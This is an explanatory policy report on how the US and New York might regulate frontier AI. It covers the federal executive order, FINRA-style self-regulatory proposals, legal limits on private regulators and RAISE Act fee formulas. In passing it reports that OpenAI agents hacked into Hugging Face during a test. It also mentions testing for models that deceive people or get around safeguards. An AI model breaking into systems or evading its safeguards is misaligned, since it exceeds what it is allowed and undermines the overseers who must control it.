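President Trump set up the formal federal system in an executive order on 2 June 2026. The White House had invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government much longer to review models. The final version followed months of infighting over who should be in charge, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

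The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to do three things:

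- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to pick those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It covers only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. The Commerce Department, where CAISI's testers work, has only a consulting role on the benchmarks and the framework. The administration seems to have valued the NSA's knowledge of hacking and ability to handle secrets above CAISI's broader experience with AI models.

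Stan reports that in July the government was negotiating with developers over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad. It finished its AI framework in early August, roughly on schedule. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details of what the framework contained (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

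The government has meanwhile restricted models without a licensing system. It imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the same month Trump disclaimed mandatory approval. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that the government then intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Gadinis writes that Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview in July only after the government signed off.

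The US government can therefore already delay a frontier model, at least when the developer is American and wants to stay on good terms with it. But it has no published standard for doing so. Developers cannot predict which results would make officials object, and the public cannot tell whether an objection was due to a dangerous capability or a political quarrel. A law that openly granted the power to block a model could make these interventions more predictable, but also more frequent.

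### Proposals for an agency that can block a release

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The AI agency could block model releases from its first day, according to Axios. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, also want outside testing before release. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, while Altman wants a US-led international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

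The comparison with aviation is only partly helpful. An aircraft has to meet written requirements, such as the ability to keep climbing safely after an engine fails at takeoff, and the manufacturer can show that it does. Frontier models have no such requirements, so the agency's early decisions would depend heavily on a few officials' judgment, as they would if DFS had to approve releases. This may still be better than having no power to stop a model that has just designed a working pathogen, because the agency could start with such obvious cases and write its standards as it learned.

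John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block the release of an AI model. Senator Bernie Sanders wants development to pause until a new cabinet agency is in place. In September 2026 Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objected to both ideas, mainly because a federal official who works for the president would have the final say. In *We need a Department of AI*, Orynbayev (2026), a former deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan, proposes an agency similar to Sanders's but without the pause. It would audit and fine developers, and its civil servants would follow the technology closely enough to draft new rules quickly. Orynbayev thinks the "AI czar" that the White House has considered would not be enough.

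Sanders's version would be by far the most disruptive, because the length of the pause would depend on how fast Congress and the new agency moved. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, almost eighteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though the country was frightened and the department consisted largely of existing agencies. An AI agency would have to hire most of its experts. Supporters of a pause might welcome a long delay, but developers would have strong reason to demand that the agency open before it was ready.

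None of these proposals has become law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the Congress elected in November to push for strong regulation but notes that any bill will have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. The president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Baird suggests that Congress first appoint a commission to report within six months, while the government immediately requires safety reviews and puts independent reviewers inside the companies.

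Even a successful law might apply too late. Several of this year's worst incidents involved models that their developers had not released, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face during a test. The power to block a release would not have stopped these incidents. An agency would also need to know what companies do with their models internally and have the authority to interrupt a training run or a test.

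### A specialist or a general agency?

The best argument for a specialist body is that it examines the model itself, which is the same whichever industry uses it. The jailbreak that the UK institute found in GPT-5.5 could have mattered to a hospital, a chemical company and a school. If each industry's regulator had to find it separately, most probably wouldn't, and those that did would duplicate one another's work. Testers also get better with practice, so a team that has examined twenty models will notice things in the next one that a new team would miss.

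Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that the industries using AI need as much attention as its developers, who cannot manage all the risks by themselves. That is a good reason to keep sector regulators involved, but it doesn't show that they could do the specialist's work. A hospital regulator can require doctors to check a model's advice, but it cannot find out whether the model deceives its developers.

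Opponents of a new specialist agency say it would take too long to build. The evidence is mixed, because skill and legal power develop at different speeds. The UK went from announcing a taskforce to publishing test results in about a year. The EU took more than five years to get from the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, to enforceable rules for frontier models. California used existing agencies and had a law in operation within months of passing it, but without any testing. A government that wants to act quickly could therefore begin testing at once and have an existing agency enforce the first rules while the legislature debates a permanent regulator.

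The more troubling objection is that a specialist body deals with only a few companies. Its staff talk to the same people every week, need their cooperation and may hope to work for them. The FTC deals with thousands of companies and would still have plenty to do without OpenAI and Anthropic. State attorneys general are even harder for one industry to win over because there are so many of them. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A developer on good terms with its specialist regulator would still have had to answer that lawsuit.

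A general agency's breadth helps protect it from the AI industry's influence, but it also means that AI is seldom the agency's most pressing problem. An incident report might reach California's emergency office in the middle of a wildfire, and the fire would rightly come first. The FTC has to divide its staff among mergers, scams, privacy and much else, and few of them could judge whether a developer's account of a failed test was plausible. They can demand every relevant document and still overlook the important paragraph. A general agency that cannot understand the evidence may rely on the developer's explanation, so the industry can influence it even without lobbying.

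Political leaders can also redirect either kind of agency without any help from developers, even if AI companies would find the agency hard to dominate. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus to security and crime. The Trump administration changed CAISI's name and mission four months later, and the FTC's chair now helps run the president's AI policy.

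A government can divide the work between bodies. A specialist could test models and publish its findings, while a consumer agency or an attorney general, who would not need developers' goodwill, decided whether to punish developers. The United States already has agencies that could do most of this, but no law connects their work. CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and the FTC can require documents but has no testing program. If CAISI found a dangerous flaw and the developer refused to fix it, CAISI could publish a warning or tell another agency, which would have to work out whether any of its existing powers applied.

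## Should AI have an industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA?

A government can hand most of the work of regulating an industry to a private body instead of dividing it among public agencies. Every company in the industry has to join and fund the body, which writes and enforces rules under a public agency's supervision. American stockbrokers have worked under such self-regulatory organizations (SROs) since the 1930s, and their current one is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed something similar for AI, and within days it emerged that the US Treasury secretary had helped draft a separate plan.

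### How FINRA works

FINRA's legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which let brokers form associations to police themselves if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) registered and supervised those associations. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC at the time, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped never to need. The main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 individuals.

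The name "self-regulatory" is a little misleading, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. Unlike a trade association's members, who can resign when they dislike a rule, a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop doing business with the public. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that SROs can investigate, judge and fine their members, and shut them out of the market.

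FINRA's staff draft its rules and its board approves them. The SEC must then publish most rules for comment and approve them before they take effect. It can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" existing rules, but rarely does, according to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). The board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one.

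The firms fund FINRA through charges based on their revenue, staff, branches and trading. These bring in well over $1 billion a year without any vote in Congress. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, but its own policy is to spend them only on purposes that its board approves separately, so that it doesn't need fines to pay salaries.

Examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and the riskier ones more often. When they catch a firm breaking a rule, it usually settles. A firm that fights the charge goes before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. It can then appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

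FINRA's critics object to it for different reasons. At a House hearing in March 2026, an investor advocate called the current revision of its rulebook a "path towards securities industry appeasement" (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Witnesses generally wanted FINRA to stay independent, but with closer SEC oversight. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that the Examiner had argued a year earlier for abolishing such bodies because they are private organizations that use government power without answering to anyone. It still concludes that the model may suit AI, because AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking.

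### What Hassabis proposed

The best-known proposal for a FINRA-style AI regulator is Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He proposes that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Industry would probably provide most of the money. Hassabis wants the body to be well funded because it would have to hire excellent researchers and run large-scale tests.

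The body would decide which models to cover using benchmarks, which it would update as AI improved. A developer whose model scored above the thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab" and would share each new frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, even if it came from abroad or its weights were public.

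Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) treats this as one of the body's two main powers. Thomas reports that Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

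Defining frontier models by what they can do would fix the main flaw in New York's threshold, which counts only the computing used in training. But someone has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether a model is covered. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would have a reason to test it halfheartedly or put off testing until after release.

Thirty days is short but may be workable. METR, an independent evaluator, had a month in spring 2026 to study unreleased models at four developers at once, according to Gadinis. An evaluator with more staff and guaranteed access could presumably do more in the same time. The essay does not propose reviewing models that a developer uses only internally, so the body might not have seen the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

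The most doubtful part is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Hassabis would make testing compulsory once the tests are "effective and robust", but does not say who would decide that. The American electricity industry is a discouraging precedent. Its reliability council ran on voluntary standards from 1968, though many people in the industry knew that this was too weak. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress passed a law for mandatory standards in 2005, and they became enforceable in 2007. If AI follows the same course, testing will stay voluntary until there has been a disaster.

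Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's recommendations, according to Claims Journal (2026). Stigler would have found their praise suspicious. Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups and universities whose models are behind the frontier, so it wouldn't obviously protect large developers from small ones. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face tests its rivals had helped write.

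### What became of the Treasury plan

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a new AI regulator. Claims Journal, which carried the report, describes an independent body that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, and give both Wall Street and the AI industry a larger part in setting safety standards. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet looked at it. It was still unclear how the body would be funded, what it would test, or what the SEC would do. Republican Senator Dave McCormick also supported the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

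The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which called for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for the developers of the most advanced models. Officials circulated the draft internally for some weeks before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported the delay on 28 August.

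Accounts differ on who would have supervised the new body. Bloomberg reported in July that the SEC would do so, but by mid-September Gadinis described a body that would report to a Treasury official. The plan may have changed between those dates. The choice of supervisor matters because the SEC has supervised SROs for almost ninety years, while the Treasury has no comparable experience and, in Thomas's view, is too far removed from the technology.

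On 14 September President Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They had already done or promised some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

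Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation. These commitments are much weaker than the rules of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA, which can put a broker out of business for ignoring them. An AI company that breaks its promise to the president faces no comparable penalty.

The accord got deadlines on 3 December, when the companies met the president's Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. These controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027,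 and each company will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the deadlines are still voluntary and that there is none for finishing an audit.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Nearly all brokers, by law | Developers above a benchmark threshold, at first voluntarily | Six companies, voluntarily |
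| Who sets the standards? | FINRA, with SEC approval | The new body, under federal oversight | Each company for itself |
| Who checks? | FINRA's examiners | The body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | An auditor that the company hires |
| What happens to a company that fails? | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Eventually, no US release | No stated penalty |

Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and therefore knows FINRA well. He could presumably revive the idea if the accord disappoints. But the administration does not seem to have issued the draft order. An order alone could not have created a real FINRA for AI anyway, because only Congress can make private companies join such a body and obey its rules.

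Thomas, who began arguing for an AI version of FINRA in Lawfare in April, agrees that such a body needs legislation but sees ways to start without it. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would protect developers from antitrust suits while they worked together on safety. Federal agencies could then refuse to buy models from developers that ignored the resulting standards. That would put real pressure only on companies that want government contracts.

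### How much do AI developers resemble brokers?

FINRA's rules took decades to develop, and its examiners can usually tell whether a firm has broken one. For example, a broker must look for the best price reasonably available to a customer, so an examiner can compare a trade with the prices other dealers were quoting at that moment. An AI body would have to develop its tests while enforcing them, so a developer that failed one could argue, perhaps correctly, that the test was wrong.

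FINRA has 3,200 member firms and can expel one without most investors ever noticing. An AI body might have only half a dozen full members, some of them with hundreds of millions of users. Expelling one could disrupt hospitals, banks and much of the software industry, so the body would be very reluctant to do it, and the members would know that. It would have to rely mostly on lesser penalties, such as delaying a single model or requiring extra tests.

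Having few members does make inspection easier. Banking regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round, and an AI body could do the same at every developer.

The number of members also affects how they treat one another. Thomas argues that developers will want the rules enforced, because each rule costs some companies more than others and some company will always gain when a rival is held to it. Common rules were also central to the April proposal in Lawfare, because a developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. A binding rule removes that disadvantage. Both arguments are reasonable, but six companies can also quietly agree to be lenient with one another much more easily than 3,200 can.

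The third difference is how well the SEC could supervise the regulator. If FINRA is too lenient with a broker, the SEC can use its own investigators and bring the case itself. But the SEC has nobody who could repeat a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, and it isn't set up for the classified work involved. INSEAD Knowledge notes that regulators know less than companies do even in finance, and that the gap in AI is wider and probably growing. If the SEC oversaw an AI body, it would therefore have to accept most of that body's technical judgments.

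Thomas would solve this by turning the testing part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, into the supervisor. It would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals and decide which developers had to join. This seems clearly better than using the SEC, although CAISI has never regulated anyone and would have to learn how while supervising some of the world's richest companies.

If CAISI's testers are good enough for that, they could also regulate the developers directly. Thomas prefers an SRO mainly because it could pay more and move faster. He puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year and doubts that Congress will ever let a civil servant earn that. A hundred such engineers would cost about ten times DIGIT's whole budget. Congress could in theory give an agency high salaries, industry funding and faster rulemaking, but Thomas says it has only ever combined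 these features in SROs. Several federal banking regulators come fairly close, though. They are funded by fees from banks and pay well above the normal civil service scale, if nowhere near $1 million. The case for a private body depends heavily on the assumption that Congress won't go further.

### Five open questions

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that a FINRA-like body could work. Nguyen was previously the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the institute that houses CAISI. They think the design matters more than the choice of model, and they list five problems that the proposals had left open in July:

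- Independence: companies would be paying for their own evaluators, as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis.
- National security: the body would discover things that belong in classified files, and foreign spies would badly want its access to unreleased models.
- Legitimacy: allies may not accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and the public may not trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
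- Access and talent: evaluators currently see what each company agrees to show them, and most of the people who can do the work are employed by those companies.
- Measurement: there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate soon goes out of date when the system it describes keeps changing.

Supporters have good answers to some of these objections. Higher pay would help a regulator attract skilled staff, and compulsory membership would largely solve the problem of access. During the voluntary stage Hassabis proposes, however, a developer that disliked its results could choose not to submit its next model.

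Thomas relies on the board to keep the regulator independent. Public governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and developers would elect the industry governors instead of getting a seat each. A new public governor would need majority support from both groups, so neither could pack the board. But this rule would also give the industry a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain it. Thomas wants governors whom developers respect, but developers might block anyone they expect to be strict.

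A narrow majority is also easy to lose. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. On a board with FINRA's numbers, if two public governors came to think like the industry, the 12–10 majority would become a 10–12 minority, though the board would still formally have 12 public governors.

For national security reasons, Thomas would bar foreign companies from joining the body, though they would have to follow its rules to operate in the United States. This avoids asking a Chinese developer to help test how well an American model can hack. The ban would not stop anyone from stealing the body's findings or bribing its staff, and FINRA's experience of handling brokers' files is poor preparation for those threats.

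The same exclusion makes the legitimacy problem worse, because a European developer would have to obey rules that its American competitors had helped to write. Thomas and Google both favor eventually having each country test its own developers and recognize other countries' approvals. That might satisfy allied governments, but not people who mainly worry about losing their jobs. A body set up to prevent catastrophes probably shouldn't try to address job losses too.

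Measurement is the hardest of the five problems, and changing who sits on the board won't solve it. Hassabis's quarterly updates and secret tests would at least keep the benchmarks from becoming outdated. Thomas would also have the body audit how developers choose data, train their models and monitor them after release, and require models to pass tests before developers deploy them internally. An inspector can often tell whether a company skipped a step even when nobody is sure what the test results mean. A new body would do well to start by checking for skipped steps, since a missing test is harder for a developer to dispute than a bad score.

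### The record of self-regulation in finance

Graham Steele, who was an assistant secretary of the Treasury under President Biden, draws a less favorable lesson from finance. In an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for SROs in AI regulation but insists that they cannot replace public oversight. He worries that a badly designed system would lock in the advantages of a few large developers and their investors at the public's expense.

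Thomas sees the same danger. Existing developers would like to decide which companies are members in a way that suits themselves, so Thomas's plan leaves that decision to the supervisor. Thomas also wants start-ups that build frontier models to be members, so that they can vote on the body's rules. This would help them, but five larger companies with similar interests could still outvote a start-up with one vote every time.

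Steele's concern has some precedent, including at FINRA's own predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks on Nasdaq, the market that the NASD owned and regulated. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of the stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, which investors paid when they traded, at 25 cents or more.

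In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to enforce its own rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. Few cases come closer to proven capture, since the industry steered its regulator and gained at the public's expense. The NASD had to give the public more representation in its governance and spend another $100 million over five years on enforcement.

Supporters of SROs can point out that the supervisor did eventually step in. But the evidence was unusually easy to get. Two academics found the pattern in price records, and an agency with its own investigators then established the cause. Nobody outside a developer has comparable records of how its unreleased models behave. If an AI SRO had agreed to overlook a problem, the supervisor might need its own access to those models to find out.

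Congress widened the SEC's authority over SROs in 1975 after self-regulation had repeatedly fallen short, according to the Cato Institute. More of the SROs' rules and disciplinary decisions became subject to federal approval or review, and the SEC gained more power to change their rules. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, but presents it as a gradual transfer of control from private regulators to the government. The government might likewise take more control of an AI body after its first serious failure, so it would make sense to give the body's supervisor the SEC's powers from the beginning.

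### Can a private body hold this much power?

American courts have long been uneasy about private organizations that make binding decisions about other people's businesses. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, together with miners, set hours and wages for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission had the final say. Roughly, the resulting private nondelegation doctrine allows a private body to help the government regulate only if it remains subordinate to the government.

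This principle became an issue for FINRA in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage, expelled for misusing customers' money and told it to stop. Alpine appealed within FINRA. In 2023 FINRA accused it of continuing and opened a fast-track case to expel it immediately. Alpine could have asked the SEC to review an expulsion, but it might have gone out of business before the SEC ruled.

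In November 2024 a divided federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Alpine was likely to win its objection to this procedure. The court let FINRA continue its case but barred it from expelling the company until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it didn't declare FINRA unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

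An AI body would face the same difficulty whenever it refused to let a developer release a model. A delay of a few months is less drastic than expulsion, but it could still cost the developer a lot of money before any official had looked at the decision. Congress could avoid much of the risk by requiring the supervisor to confirm or overturn a refusal within days. The supervisor could only do a real review if it understood the test results, which is another reason to prefer CAISI to the SEC.

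Rulemaking raises the same problem. In 2022 another federal appeals court found fault with a private horse-racing authority because the Federal Trade Commission could reject its rules but not modify them. Congress promptly gave the commission power to change them. Thomas would give the AI supervisor a similar power, but would limit the subjects it could cover and allow its changes to be challenged in court.

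This safeguard weakens one of the main attractions of an SRO, its independence from the president. Gadinis reads the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* as making every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answer to the White House. Thomas hopes that a nonprofit board, whose members the president cannot dismiss, would restore some independence. But the president could dismiss the supervisor, and the supervisor would approve the SRO's rules and could rewrite them. Giving the supervisor more power would make the SRO more likely to survive a legal challenge, but also easier for the president to control.

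Alpine also argued that if FINRA's officials exercise government power, the Constitution's rules on appointing and dismissing government officers should apply to them. The appeals court left that question open. A court that agreed with Alpine might let the president dismiss the governors too.

Gadinis concludes that an AI version of FINRA would end up under the president like any other agency, and prefers a board that writes safety standards, with independent auditors checking compliance, as in accounting. Because such a board would not punish anyone, it would need less government power, but it would depend on another authority to make developers follow its standards.

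 An AI body could probably survive these challenges if Congress wrote the law carefully, but it would be less independent than its supporters hope.

### Several regulators instead of one

A single private regulator would have no competitors and might become slow or complacent. *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes licensing several. The government would set targets, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk, and license private regulators that could show they met them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the targets, and one that let its clients miss them could lose its license.

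Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, suggested a voluntary version in 2025. Private bodies would certify developers under government oversight, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure that lawsuits put on them, so the public would be worse off if certification proved ineffective.

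If regulators compete, a developer may choose the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but it is much harder for catastrophes because they are so rare.

The small number of developers makes this problem worse. With six developers split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. FINRA doesn't have this problem, because its members can't switch to another regulator. For frontier models, a single compulsory regulator therefore looks safer than a market of competing ones, even if it is less inventive.

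California has shown interest in this approach. A 2025 bill, SB 813, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. It did not pass that year. In September 2026, Gadinis wrote that California had just "registered the inspectors", meaning the independent verifiers who check AI companies' safety work, and asked what standard they would apply. The following month, mandatory audits were still a goal for the state's lawmakers, so developers do not yet seem to have a general duty to hire these verifiers.

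## How do regulatory fees work, and what would AI developers pay?

A stockbroker can estimate its FINRA bill from figures about its own business. An AI developer registering in New York this month has much less information to work with, because the RAISE Act sets out the levy in one sentence, in section 1428(4). That sentence, in the New York State Senate's text, requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the operating expenses of administering the law, "including all direct and indirect costs".

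Direct costs presumably include the salaries of the DIGIT staff who work on the Act. Indirect costs could include part of what DFS spends on rent, computers and lawyers, or even part of the superintendent's salary. The levy probably doesn't cover the Attorney General's new AI unit, since DFS charges it, but the wording isn't entirely clear.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but for AI developers the Act neither says in proportion to what nor lets the superintendent decide. New York's legislature usually specifies a basis. Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 333*, for example, divides a pro rata levy on life insurers according to their investments in stocks and bonds. The legislature can also leave the choice to the superintendent. The New York State Senate's *Assessments* lets DFS charge pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription-drug plans for insurers, in whatever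 proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable".

DFS can probably choose the fee formula itself, because the Act gives the new office rulemaking authority (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer that disliked the formula could still argue that the legislature never authorized DFS to choose one. Withholding payment during that dispute would be risky, because paying is a condition of operating in New York.

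The Act sets no ceiling on the levy either, but in practice the state budget limits it. Under New York's constitution, an agency can't spend money from the state treasury without an appropriation, even if the money came from the companies it regulates. The legislature therefore decides how much DIGIT may spend ($10.4 million in 2026–27), and the developers reimburse the part it spends on the RAISE Act.

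DFS does not appear to have published a fee formula or amount, and EconoTimes gave no figures in its mid-November report on registration. New York's administrative procedure law treats a general formula for an agency's fees as a rule, and rules normally require at least 60 days for public comment. The Act takes effect in less than four weeks, so DFS would have to use an emergency rule or send its first bills later in 2027.

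### How DFS charges banks, insurers and virtual-currency companies

DFS already charges the industries it regulates. Section 206 of the Financial Services Law gives each industry its own levy, according to the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022). Insurers based in New York share the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums they collect on risks in the state. Banks share the cost of bank regulation in proportions that the superintendent considers fair. Together, the levies cover staff pay, rent and other overheads, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* (2020).

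Companies normally pay their estimated annual bill in four equal installments. After the year ends, DFS calculates the actual cost, collects any shortfall, and credits or refunds any overpayment. Some companies also pay for particular work, so even this system mixes a levy with a fee for service. A virtual-currency company, for instance, pays for each DFS examination it undergoes.

The levy on virtual-currency companies is the closest precedent for AI. DFS had overseen these companies since 2015, but section 206 didn't let it charge them for oversight until the legislature changed the law in April 2022. *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (Arnold & Porter, 2023) reports that DFS then needed a year to adopt a formula, and that it adopted its original proposal despite the public comments. Governor Hochul signed the final form of the RAISE Act in March 2026, so if DFS took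 as long again, AI developers would get their formula in spring 2027.

The virtual-currency formula, in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, has two parts. The first covers the hours DFS staff spend on continuing supervision, charged at an hourly rate that includes benefits and some overhead. DFS divides half of those hours according to how much virtual currency each company holds for customers, and the other half according to how many transactions the company handled in New York. For each measure, DFS sorts the companies into three groups by size. The small group pays for 5% of all the hours, the medium group for 15% and the large group for 30%, and companies in the same group split its share equally. The second part divides the remaining costs equally among all the companies.

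This works reasonably well when an industry has a few dozen companies. With half a dozen AI developers, a group might contain only one company, which would pay the group's whole share. DFS would also need new measures of size. It could use the computing power used to build a developer's models, but developers treat that as a trade secret. It could charge by the staff hours each developer takes up, but handling incident reports takes staff time, so developers would have an incentive to report less.

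Revenue is easier to check, because the Act already requires a revenue figure to decide who counts as a large developer. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a company that mostly sells advertising or groceries would pay a levy based partly on those sales. DFS could count only AI revenue, but then it would have to decide how much of a search engine's income came from the model that writes its answers.

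Banks, insurers and virtual-currency companies could end up paying for some of DIGIT's work unless the state budget provides other funding. Under a catch-all clause in Section 206, DFS charges them for operating expenses that the industry levies don't cover. The law protects each of these industries from paying for work that benefits only one of the others, but it has no similar protection against paying for AI oversight. The levy on developers may not cover all of DIGIT's costs, because DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, more than three months before the levy takes effect, and may also do work outside the RAISE Act.

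### An illustrative calculation

Suppose administering the Act costs $12 million a year, a little more than DIGIT's current appropriation, and six large developers share that cost. The companies and revenues below are invented. Developer A is a very large technology company with many other businesses, while Developer F only recently passed the $500 million threshold.

The third method is modeled on the virtual-currency formula. It assumes that supervision hours account for half the cost, and that A and B count as large on both measures of size, C and D as medium, and E and F as small. Percentages are of each company's annual revenue.

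| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Virtual-currency formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $2 million (0.0005%) | $8 million (0.002%) | $2.8 million (0.0007%) |
| B | $150 billion | $2 million (0.0013%) | $3 million (0.002%) | $2.8 million (0.0019%) |
| C | $30 billion | $2 million (0.0067%) | $600,000 (0.002%) | $1.9 million (0.0063%) |
| D | $15 billion | $2 million (0.013%) | $300,000 (0.002%) | $1.9 million (0.013%) |
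| E | $4 billion | $2 million (0.05%) | $80,000 (0.002%) | $1.3 million (0.033%) |
| F | $1 billion | $2 million (0.2%) | $20,000 (0.002%) | $1.3 million (0.13%) |

Any company that trains frontier models could easily afford these fees. The most F would pay is $2 million, which is about what two good AI engineers cost by Thomas's estimate. But some methods would charge small companies a much larger fraction of their revenue. A has 400 times F's revenue, so with equal shares, F would pay 400 times as large a fraction of its revenue as A. Under the virtual-currency formula, A would pay about twice as much as F, so F's fraction would still be about 200 times as large.

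Suppose A leaves, perhaps by withdrawing from New York. The office still costs $12 million, so the other five must cover A's share. With equal shares, each company's bill rises from $2 million to $2.4 million. If shares depend on revenue, every bill triples, and B's goes from $3 million to $9 million. Under the virtual-currency formula, B becomes the only large company and pays $4.8 million instead of $2.8 million. If F left instead, the others' bills would barely change under a revenue formula, but with equal shares they would again pay $2.4 million each.

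Mergers have a similar effect. If DFS charged equal shares and C bought D, the combined company would pay $2.4 million instead of the $4 million the two had paid separately, and the other four companies would make up the difference.

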